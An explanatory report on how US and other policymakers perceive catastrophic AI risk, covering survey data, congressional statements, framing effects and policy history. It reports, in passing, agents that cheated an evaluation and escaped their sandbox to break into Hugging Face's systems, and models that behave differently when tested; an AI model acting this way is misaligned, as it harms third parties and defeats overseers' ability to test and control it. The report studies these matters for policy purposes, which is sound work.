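# How policymakers understand catastrophic AI risk, and what race framings do to their judgement

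## What policymakers are asked to judge

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on the scale of millions of deaths or worse, up to human extinction. No such catastrophe has happened, but governments still have to decide whether to restrict AI, fund it, test it, put it into weapons or negotiate over it with other states. Most of the people who make those decisions are not AI specialists, so their choices depend a good deal on what they believe about AI and whom they trust on the subject.

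*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study by Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) for the research organisation RAND, names cyberattacks, the misuse of biological weapons and loss of human control as the harms that cause concern. In the first two, a person intends harm and AI helps, whereas loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm.

### Misuse and loss of control

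Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, gives an example from 2025. Several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards, although they had not shown that a novice could build a weapon this way. An attacker would also need materials, and Bengio and colleagues found it hard to assess how much that obstacle still holds people back.

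Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. It can happen without anyone wanting it, because developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback instead of writing their behaviour line by line. A system may therefore learn something other than what its developers intended. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead.

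This kind of mismatch between the goal a system pursues and the goal people meant it to have is called misalignment. A more capable system does not necessarily behave better. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a brief in which a United Nations scientific panel said that better planning helps a system that makes random mistakes but can make a system with a bad objective worse. The panel's example was an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. While cheating on an evaluation, agents under test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

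Whether that counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which seems to exclude the Hugging Face intrusion because people halted it. The UN panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) uses a looser test, under which humans have lost control if they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An official who hears the phrase in a briefing would do well to ask which meaning the speaker intends.

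### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across nearly all of them. It matters to the argument about control because people would be trying to supervise something more capable than they are.

The US government now uses almost the same term, "super intelligence", for AI in general. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. So it already applies to America.gov, a portal that answers the public's questions about government services.

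That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in the older sense of the word (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Anyone who read the word in the federal sense would conclude that their bill banned tools the government itself uses, such as its help desk. The confusion has lasted, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. A space and two capital letters may distinguish the two terms in print, but they sound the same in a committee hearing.

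### Who decides

Policymakers and elites here are legislators, officials, military officers, heads of government and their close advisers, and the company leaders who have regular access to them. American office-holders have unusual influence because many of the leading AI companies are American.

Legislators write laws, approve spending and can compel people to testify, but a legislature can have all this power over AI without any single body responsible for understanding it. After the November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both houses of the US Congress, Senator Ed Markey promised so many subpoenas that printing them would require new forests. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which quotes him, also relays a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would cut into their own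 committees' jurisdiction.

Agencies carry out laws and presidential orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an order of June 2026 directs them to protect federal computer systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on security. The order also asks developers to give agency staff a month's access to advanced models before public release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

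The armed forces decide how much independence to give AI in weapons. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises a presidential memorandum that calls for a new directive on autonomous weapons. The memorandum also tells departments to make sure that no company or other body can, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system on which American forces depend. This would prevent a supplier from switching off equipment in the middle of a war, but it also bears on loss of control because it affects who may intervene when a system misbehaves.

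Heads of government issue orders, choose who advises them, and can deal directly with their counterparts abroad. In October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead an AI task force that also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). An intelligence director and a treasury secretary will have different worries about AI than a computer scientist would.

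Company leaders hold no public office, but they are often present when policy is discussed. On the day Trump signed the renaming order, he and the speaker of the House hosted a summit whose guests included the heads of Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic (TechCentral.ie, *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House also announced an accord with the industry that day, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Politicians also try to influence the companies. According to Lau and colleagues, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, Trump lobbied the board directly, and Huang had the job back 11 days later.

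These leaders also know things that officials do not, such as how their companies trained a model, what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests. The companies keep much of this private, so a government that wants to judge the danger has to get part of its evidence from the firms it might restrain.

### Why the judgement is hard

With most dangers, a minister can ask how often they have happened before. Insurers count floods and regulators count reactor accidents, but nobody can count AI catastrophes, so people usually compare AI with nuclear weapons instead. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a Federation of American Scientists briefing booklet for policymakers, Andrew Reddie and two colleagues explain why the analogy fits badly. Nuclear weapons began inside government and were controlled by a few actors, whereas private firms build AI, which has many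 uses and spreads quickly among states, businesses and everyone else. Arms control and export rules were developed for separate technologies held by a few actors.

Policymakers can't settle these questions by deferring to experts, because the experts disagree about what kind of thing AI is. Some regard the risks as hype, some expect a powerful but "normal" technology that institutions will absorb over decades, and some take superintelligence seriously. The Federation of American Scientists booklet shows how these views lead to different advice on AI-assisted cyberattacks. On the hype view, the concern is overrated. On the normal-technology view, better defences will spread in time. Those who take superintelligence seriously may want a revolutionary approach to regulation, and soon. Experts are just as divided over loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report that some find human extinction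 plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

A real event does not necessarily bring the experts to agreement either. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the UN panel had treated the Hugging Face breach as a technical mystery when it was mainly a failure of corporate oversight and a matter for ordinary liability. The panel also pointed to neglect of basic cybersecurity, but the two sides disagree over whether there was also a more worrying cause, training methods that produce agents with goals of their own. A minister who hears both accounts cannot choose between them by learning that the breach took place, because both accept that it did.

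Evidence about AI risk also goes out of date quickly. The February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues rests on research from before December 2025. It estimated that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and it judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. It also noted that the length of task agents could manage had been doubling roughly every seven months, so the half-hour figure would be out of date within the year. In a United Nations release that September, Yoshua Bengio, who had chaired the report and was now co-chair of the UN panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it had "all three" come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". This is a large change of tone in seven months, though it does not flatly contradict the February report, because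 the panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

Policy studies become dated in the same way. Romanosky and colleagues at RAND questioned 24 US-based experts in January and February 2025 and published the results in March 2026. The experts thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, and they rated mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least promising measures. Those judgements may be sound, but the experts made them more than a year before the incident that the UN panel examined.

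Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If a government acts early, it may lock in rules that do not work, but if it waits for proof, it may leave people exposed to harm. Better testing would ease the dilemma, but testing has become less reliable because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A model that passes a test may be safe, or it may only have behaved differently during the test.

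These judgements are harder because the risks cross borders. A pathogen made in one country can spread to others. Once developers release an open-weight model, whose inner settings anyone can download, they cannot recall it. The UN panel warned that a local failure of AI agents could spread across national boundaries, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. But a legislature's authority mostly ends at its country's border. It can impose strict rules at home and accept their drawbacks, and the country will still face the consequences of whatever developers abroad choose to do. At this point, discussions of AI policy tend to turn to other countries and who is ahead.

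### How wording changes a choice

Describing a problem differently can change what people decide about it, even when the facts stay the same. Psychologists call this a framing effect. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) provides the classic demonstration. It defines a decision frame as a person's conception of the available acts, their possible outcomes and the chance that each act leads to each outcome.

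Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme and 28% chose the second.

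A separate group of 155 read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain outcome, and 78% took the gamble. Both groups faced the same choice, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. The gamble also saves 200 people on average.

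In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost adds a little less to the feeling than the one before. When outcomes are described as lives saved, the reference point is everyone dying. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the sure thing. When outcomes are described as deaths, the reference point is everyone surviving, and 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble.

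These were classroom questionnaires about an imaginary disease, and they gave exact probabilities that officials will not have for AI. Still, Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among physicians and university faculty, so training and seniority do not always prevent it.

A race framing describes AI development as a contest between nations that one side will win and the other lose. A US executive order of November 2025, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, uses this framing when it places America "in a race for global technology dominance". In the disease problem, the two descriptions were equivalent, so people who changed their choice when the description changed were being inconsistent. A race framing, however, contains claims about the world that may be true or false, so a leader who changes course on hearing them has not necessarily made a mistake.

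The remaining questions are how leaders come to take catastrophic AI risk seriously, when they do, and how the race framing affects their judgement of it.

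## What officials and legislators believe about the risk

People often say that a senator or a general "takes AI risk seriously", which can mean at least five things: that the official has heard of the risk, gives it some real probability, judges that probability too high to accept, says so in public, or acts on it. Politicians don't always go through these in order, and some act without having done all the others.

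### Five things that come apart

In September 2026, after two researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned publicly of human extinction, Trump dismissed the risk, at least in public, telling reporters he had no concerns about it. According to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*, he worried instead that America would be in "a very bad position" if it failed to win at AI. His administration has still done things that a worried government might do. Its June order asks developers for early access to advanced models, and Trump has said he favours "kill switches" for AI systems, as Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* notes. But it is risky to infer officials' beliefs from such safeguards, since a government may want early access because of cyberattacks without having any view about extinction.

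Some members of Congress expect AI to become very powerful but seem to fear only that China will build it first. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that sorts members by their public statements, puts five Republicans in this group. One of them, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, has said that if the country falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Bernie Sanders also expects very powerful AI, but he wants to ban superintelligence. You can therefore infer little about whether politicians expect a catastrophe from the fact that they expect AGI, and expecting AGI may even make some of them keener to build it quickly.

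Two officials can agree on the probability of catastrophe and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. If both put it at 3%, one may accept that risk in return for new medicines and a lead over China, while the other may think it monstrous. They differ in risk tolerance, the highest probability of catastrophe that a person says is acceptable in return for AI's benefits. Because they don't disagree about AI itself, more technical evidence might not bring them any closer.

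Some people worry about the risk but say little about it publicly. The Institute for Security and Technology remarks in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release about a survey of national security practitioners, that strong anonymous support for mandatory regulation has not led to broad public calls for it. That support came mainly from 42 people who answered a section on cybersecurity, 93% of whom favoured mandatory rules for AI's cyber risks. Current officials may have good reasons not to campaign for regulation under their own names, so their silence is weak evidence about what they think.

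Public alarm does not guarantee action. At a Senate hearing in July 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, said that the experts building AI were "warning of human extinction" and that he meant to use the hearing "to write laws" (Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023)). Three years later, with dozens of lawmakers promoting proposals after the September warnings, Hindustan Times still reported little sign that Congress would pass its first law overseeing AI models. Congressional staff seem to have been similarly doubtful. In Punchbowl News' spring 2026 poll, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 11% of those polled thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass before the current Congress ended, the same share as for a bitterly contested elections bill.

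Blumenthal may still have meant what he said, since one senator can hold a hearing or write a bill but cannot make 99 others vote for it. Sanders did roughly what a senator outside the majority can do when he announced his bill and renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). It is sensible to judge officials' actions by how they use the powers of their office. A bill with no prospect of passing is weaker evidence of conviction than a president's order that upsets a powerful industry, because it carries less political risk.

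### A survey of national security practitioners

The most detailed evidence about what officials think in private comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, IST surveyed people with experience in defence, intelligence, diplomacy and related fields. It sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed questionnaires of more than 70 questions. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report the results in *AI and the Future of National Security*.

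Some 87% of the survey's respondents serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and the group includes former under secretaries and retired generals. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Defense Department and 36% in the State Department. Only 17%, or about 16 people, had worked in Congress, and that figure combines members, staff and employees of support agencies. The survey therefore mostly reflects the views of people with executive branch experience and provides very little evidence about legislators. Every respondent was based in the United States, so it also provides no evidence about Chinese officials.

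IST used a convenience sample, recruiting through professional networks and asking participants to suggest others instead of drawing names at random. The group is unusually interested in AI, and 85% deal with its risks or opportunities as part of their job. Officials who never think about AI were unlikely to be invited and would have had little reason to spend 30 to 50 minutes taking part, even for the $150 that IST offered.

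The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, also hosts a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely. The funding is no reason to think anyone tampered with the answers, but it could have affected who agreed to take part, since people who regard the subject as hype may not want to help. In a foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive Philip Reiner write that they chose the sample size to keep the group from being "overly biased in either direction". Sample size can't prevent that bias, because a thousand people recruited in the same way would probably lean in the same direction. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say in their discussion of limitations that the sample probably overrepresents people who care about AI policy.

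#### Timelines

The respondents expect powerful AI soon. Their median best guess for "AGI-like" systems was 2032, and 80% gave a date no later than 2035. The median date for the move to superintelligence was 2038. 81% of respondents expected that move within ten years of AGI, and twenty people said it would never happen. Those two groups include nearly everybody, so hardly any respondents seem to expect AI to reach the human level and then improve slowly for decades.

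Respondents to IST's survey were less sure that reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system: 39% were confident, another 5% were very confident, and 39% were sceptical. Some rejected the question's terms. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence were not "useful constructs to inform policy", and others suspected companies of stretching the definitions to attract investment.

#### Loss of control

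IST then asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents said at least 10%. But respondents were deeply split. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that answers clustered toward the two ends, so perhaps few respondents gave an answer near the median.

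It is unclear what the respondents took "outside human control" to mean. The Institute for Security and Technology press release describes a scenario with "no way to regain it", which is close to the strict definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*, but the main report omits those words when it gives the result. Under the UN panel's looser definition, the Hugging Face intrusion might already count as loss of control.

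The figure also changed as people retold it. The press release states that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, which confuses the median probability with a share of people. Half the respondents gave 33% or less, and about a quarter gave 75% or more, so the share who thought it more likely than not must lie between a quarter and a half. The press release's figure may happen to be close to that share. A less defensible version appears in Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, which collects remarks from the launch event. There the survey's lead author says that respondents are "very confident" AI will operate outside human control within the decade, though most of them were not. These errors matter because a busy official is much more likely to hear a sentence from a launch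 event than to read a 90-page report.

#### Catastrophe

IST asked how likely AI was to kill more than 10 million people before 2050. Of the respondents, 26% chose a probability of 10% or more and, according to the press release, 40% chose at least 5%. Most answers were lower, typically between 1% and 5%. Asked about human extinction within 50 years, a majority chose a probability below 1%.

The typical respondent sees a 33% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years, but only a few percent chance that it kills 10 million people over more than twice that time. Respondents may think that AI systems could slip out of control in some places and do damage, but that people would cope and the harm would stop well short of mass death. The format of the questions may also explain the gap. Respondents could give any number for loss of control but picked from ranges for catastrophe,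 and a list of ranges that starts with very small numbers may have made small numbers seem normal. Both explanations could be true, but in either case it would be a mistake to quote the 33% as a forecast of disaster.

The respondents worried more about deliberate misuse of AI than about loss of control. When IST asked them to rank threats from AI to American national security, 72% put deliberate misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, in their top three. For humans gradually ceding agency to AI, the figure was 39%, the same as for security flaws in AI systems and lower than for automated disinformation.

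#### How much risk is too much

The survey's main novelty is that it asked officials what odds of an AI catastrophe they would accept, as well as what they thought the odds were. Shanahan and Reiner explain that they had in mind the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to consider the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go ahead.

Respondents varied widely in the highest catastrophic risk they would tolerate. About 35% set the limit below 1%, while 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who would tolerate a risk of 20% or more. Another 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit. Some of them may have found the question impossible to answer, and others may think that no number could determine whether such a risk is acceptable.

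The survey's most quoted result, that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable, comes from these two questions. Only 56 people gave a usable answer to both. The executive summary correctly describes the 61% as a share of those who answered both questions, but the foreword calls it "a majority of respondents", and the press release doesn't say what group the percentage refers to. The headcounts below are calculated from the published percentages.

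| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher range than the limit | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| Same range as the limit | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| Lower range than the limit | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No usable answer to both questions | 55 | – | 50% |

The 61% is therefore 34 people, or 31% of the whole sample. It also includes the nine in the second row. Because respondents chose ranges, someone who picked "1% to under 5%" for both questions might have had in mind a risk of 2% and a limit of 4%, and would then find the risk acceptable. Without those nine, the people who clearly think the risk exceeds their limit are less than half even of the 56.

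It would also be misleading to say that "only 31%" are worried, because the 55 people who did not give both answers have not said that they find the risk acceptable. The true figure for the sample would be 31% if all of them thought the risk was within their limit and 80% if all of them thought it was above it, a range too wide to be much use. Even if the 56 who gave both answers were a random sample, a majority at least this large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time if the community were evenly divided.

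IST's question also brought in national competition, by asking how much risk society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of "AI leadership". People might accept more risk to stay ahead of a rival than they would for better medicines alone, or they might object to that goal and accept less. IST did not give half the sample a different wording, so nobody can tell how much the phrase affected the answers.

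Despite these caveats, the result is useful. At least 25 experienced people, most of them probably current or former officials, think their country is running a higher risk of mass death from AI than it should. It is hard to think of another technology the government actively promotes for which this is true.

#### What they want done

On the trade-off between speed and safety, 38% of respondents chose "balanced", 32% leaned toward safety or strongly prioritised it, and 29% did the same for speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as slightly skewed toward caution, which is fair, though the gap amounts to only about three people. Strong views were less evenly split, with 12% strongly prioritising safety and 2% strongly prioritising speed. The report does not break these answers down by risk estimate, so readers cannot tell whether the 25 people whose estimates exceeded their own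 limit are the ones who want to slow down.

Respondents were clearer about what they would avoid. Asked what sort of AI to prioritise, only 10% picked systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, although the leading companies are going in roughly that direction. Nearly everyone (96%) said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

On international agreements, 61% of respondents said the United States should pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, while 10% were opposed and 17% were uncertain. Most of the others gave conditional support, with doubts about how to design or enforce an agreement. This result is separate from the 61% figure on risk tolerance. The question was about weapons, and someone could support a treaty on autonomous drones while opposing any limit on how fast companies develop AI. The same respondents ranked international coordination last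 among ways to reduce catastrophic risk, with 44% confident in it. Presumably some of them think an agreement is worth pursuing even though it probably won't work.

#### How close this comes to private belief

IST promised confidentiality and published only aggregate figures and unattributed quotes, so serving officials could be frank without risking their careers. This makes the survey better evidence of private belief than any collection of speeches. However, sixteen people answered in an interview, where it is harder to say something that might sound foolish or callous.

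A bigger difficulty is that people may not have a specific probability in mind, since most officials never have to put a number on the end of civilisation. IST asked respondents for the dates by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of AGI or superintelligence. The dates have to come in that order, because the chance that something has happened by a given year can't fall as the years go by. Seventeen respondents gave dates in an order that made no sense, and two more had them exactly backwards. That 19 of 111 people made this mistake is a reason to be careful with the probabilities they gave for catastrophe. They were also answering 70 other questions, and might well have given different figures the following week.

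The results might also be different now because the survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said in the press release that she was sure such incidents would have influenced the results. The survey is best read as a baseline from just before officials had a real case to think about.

### What members of Congress have said

No one has had members of Congress complete a questionnaire like IST's. The closest substitute is the forum post mentioned above, *What Washington Says About AGI*, whose author spent a few hundred dollars using language models to research every member. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements about AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on three scales: how seriously they took AGI, how worried they were about a danger to all of humanity, and how much they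 focused on competition with China. The author compared the scores with a standard measure of how liberal or conservative each member is.

Claude found no substantial quotes about AI for 151 members of Congress, more than a quarter of the total. The author judged that about 20 of the rest took AGI seriously, around 4% of all members.

The post lists 21 members of Congress: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Sanders, an independent. The author describes seven of them, six of whom are Republicans, as only or mostly concerned with losing to China. Nine of the ten Democrats and four of the ten Republicans, including Josh Hawley of Missouri, get at least a qualified label for concern about safety. So expecting AGI was not a partisan matter in Congress in early 2026, but there were signs that members' concerns about it were becoming partisan. The author found that most of the members with the highest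 scores for existential concern were Democrats, but admitted that the graph as a whole looked mostly like noise.

The numbers are small and the method is rough, as the author acknowledges. The post describes the code as "vibe-coded", slang for letting an AI write the program without much checking. The author spot-checked some scores and cross-referenced the quotes, but did not have a second model verify the research. When commenters asked about this, the author agreed that a verification pass would be good and called the scoring functions "pretty noisy". Some of the labels rest on very little evidence. For Hawley, the post quotes the line "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", which shows that he opposes transhumanism but gives little indication of how likely he thinks catastrophe is.

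Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, is on the list, with a note that the evidence is very limited. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes her asking a witness at a House hearing whether a loss of control by any country, including the US, could produce an independent superintelligence that the whole world would have to deal with. But legislators ask questions for many reasons, such as getting a witness's answer on the record, and a model cannot determine from a transcript which reason applied. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican who is not among the 21 people on the list, said at the same hearing that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many committee members.

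A score of zero on the China scale covers both members who never mention China and members who have considered the rivalry and decided it is irrelevant. Anyone assembling a coalition for an agreement with Beijing would want to tell the two groups apart.

The post also argues that those who know the technology fear it. It cites three of the members most concerned about safety, all of whom have technical backgrounds: Bill Foster, a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s; Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree; and Don Beyer, who is studying for a master's in machine learning at 75. Three cases are too few to support this claim, and the post does not count the technically trained members who are unconcerned. Beyer might also have been worried before he began his studies, since a person who is alarmed by AI has a good reason to study it.

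The data's deepest limitation, which better models would not fix, is that they show only what members have said in public. A commenter who had recently started working in politics warned that this isn't the same as what members believe, and that it has to be compared with how they vote. A politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, because every bill has some flaw to point to. The reverse happens too. The post codes Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, as mostly concerned about China and not about safety. In March 2026, two months after the post appeared, she introduced a bill to restrict the military's use of AI in lethal force, domestic surveillance and nuclear weapons. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list the bill among the responses to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

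Silence is even harder to interpret than speech. The 151 members without quotes may know nothing about AI, or they may have views they see no advantage in sharing. By September, Ted Cruz of Texas was calling AI "scary stuff" on television and Mark Kelly of Arizona was saying Washington had to wake up. Neither was on the list in January. Public statements can't show whether they changed their minds in between or had held these views all along and waited until it was safe to share them.

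Still, this approach identifies members by name, which IST's anonymous survey does not. Researchers can compare what each member said with what they proposed and how they voted, whereas nobody can check whether the survey respondents who reported alarm went on to act on it. The coding can also be repeated every few months at little cost.

### Polls of elected officials

Conventional polls of elected officials are older and less dramatic. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so they allow a rare comparison of officials' views before and after its release.

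The share of officials who expected AI's overall effects up to the year 2100 to be negative rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023, while the share expecting positive effects fell from 37% to 22%. Support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Hatz and colleagues caution that other things besides ChatGPT's release happened that year.

These officials were mostly thinking of harms short of catastrophe. The harms that most of them expected by 2050 were more surveillance (83%), misinformation (69%), weaker data security (64%), political polarisation (59%) and threats to American democracy (53%). Many were unsure about larger dangers, and 24% had no answer on whether AI would make a war between great powers more or less likely. More than half (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their own jobs. A local official who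 expects AI to be bad for the world by 2100 is at least as likely to be thinking of unemployment or fake news as of extinction.

The two parties held similar views of most of AI's risks and benefits but differed much more on what to do. This is another case in which beliefs about risk did not determine support for action, and it suggests that convincing a politician of a danger is not enough if their party distrusts the remedy.

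Polls of national legislators are scarcer. In May 2023 the polling firm YouGov questioned 108 British members of Parliament for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy, and weighted the sample to match the House of Commons. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% were optimistic about AI and just 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Thom Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* (2023) adds that, in the same poll, 27% were more pessimistic than optimistic and 29% were unsure. Only 9% thought AI's effects would be fairly distributed. Other questions covered credit scores, spam filters and the moderation of harmful content.

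None of the published results deals with catastrophe, and views on it can't be inferred from the question about optimism, which is about what someone thinks will probably happen. An MP might expect AI to do a great deal of good on the whole and also think there is a 5% chance that it kills millions.

In America, pollsters have surveyed congressional staff, who draft much of the legislation. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of aides preferred a combination of federal and state rules for AI over a single federal mandate. That preference concerns who should regulate AI, and an aide could hold it whether they feared extinction or deepfakes.

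No published poll seems to have asked members of the European Parliament or of any national legislature, including Britain's, about catastrophic AI risk, though one in a smaller country could easily have escaped notice. There is no great practical obstacle to such a poll. In September and October 2025, Savanta interviewed 100 British MPs about deliberative democracy and weighted the results by party, region, age, length of service and size of majority (Savanta's *Deliberative Democracy Polling* (2026)). With a few more questions, it could have asked the same MPs how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and how likely it would have to be before they wanted to stop AI development.

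## How warnings and incidents moved governments, 2023 to 2026

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that pushes a known problem up the political agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events. Such events do harm or hint at worse harm to come, and officials hear of them at about the same time as the public, so nobody can deal with them quietly. John Kingdon, writing in the 1980s, thought focusing events seldom produced a law by themselves. Someone also needs a workable proposal ready, and politicians have to take it up before attention moves elsewhere.

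AI is an awkward case for this theory because there has been no catastrophe to focus attention. Governments have had to react to smaller incidents and to warnings from people who build the technology. Voters and companies were also pressing them, often about other issues.

### The 2023 wave

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within months people who had never thought much about AI were using it at work. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released the Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories agreed in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives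 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was short enough for people who agreed on little else to sign, and it proposed no policy.

Two weeks before the statement, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked a Senate subcommittee to license powerful models. Politicians responded to the statement quickly. Blumenthal's hearing on extinction followed in July, and from September to December Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI. At the first, he asked the technology executives whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. The forums led to a road map in May 2024 that was more specific about research money than about rules. Hindustan Times counts such working groups and road maps among the efforts that never got a bill past the early stages.

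At the end of October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest new models to report their safety test results to the government. He did not need a new law because the order used the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. Two days later, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, opened the summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm. The declaration was not binding, but Britain and the United States both set up institutes to test models.

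All this happened without a disaster or even a major incident. A popular product had made AI hard to ignore, and then famous insiders said publicly that it might kill everyone. Government action also suited the companies for a while, since the leading laboratories were asking for rules they could afford to follow.

### Retreat, and a hearing in June 2025

Biden's reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months, until Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked the order that contained it. Trump then took more than 16 months to issue a fuller order of his own, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). In California, Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a way to shut down their models. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, the successor to Bletchley, that nobody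 would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". That July the White House published an AI Action Plan built around winning a race.

A change of president explains much of this, but the warnings had also gone beyond what anyone could observe at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made this point even though he signed the 2023 statement. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reports his view that "doomerism" peaked in 2023 and 2024 and often used exaggerated language. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying them for misalignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If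 he is right, politicians who lost interest in 2024 were not simply negligent, though they did pass up two years in which to prepare.

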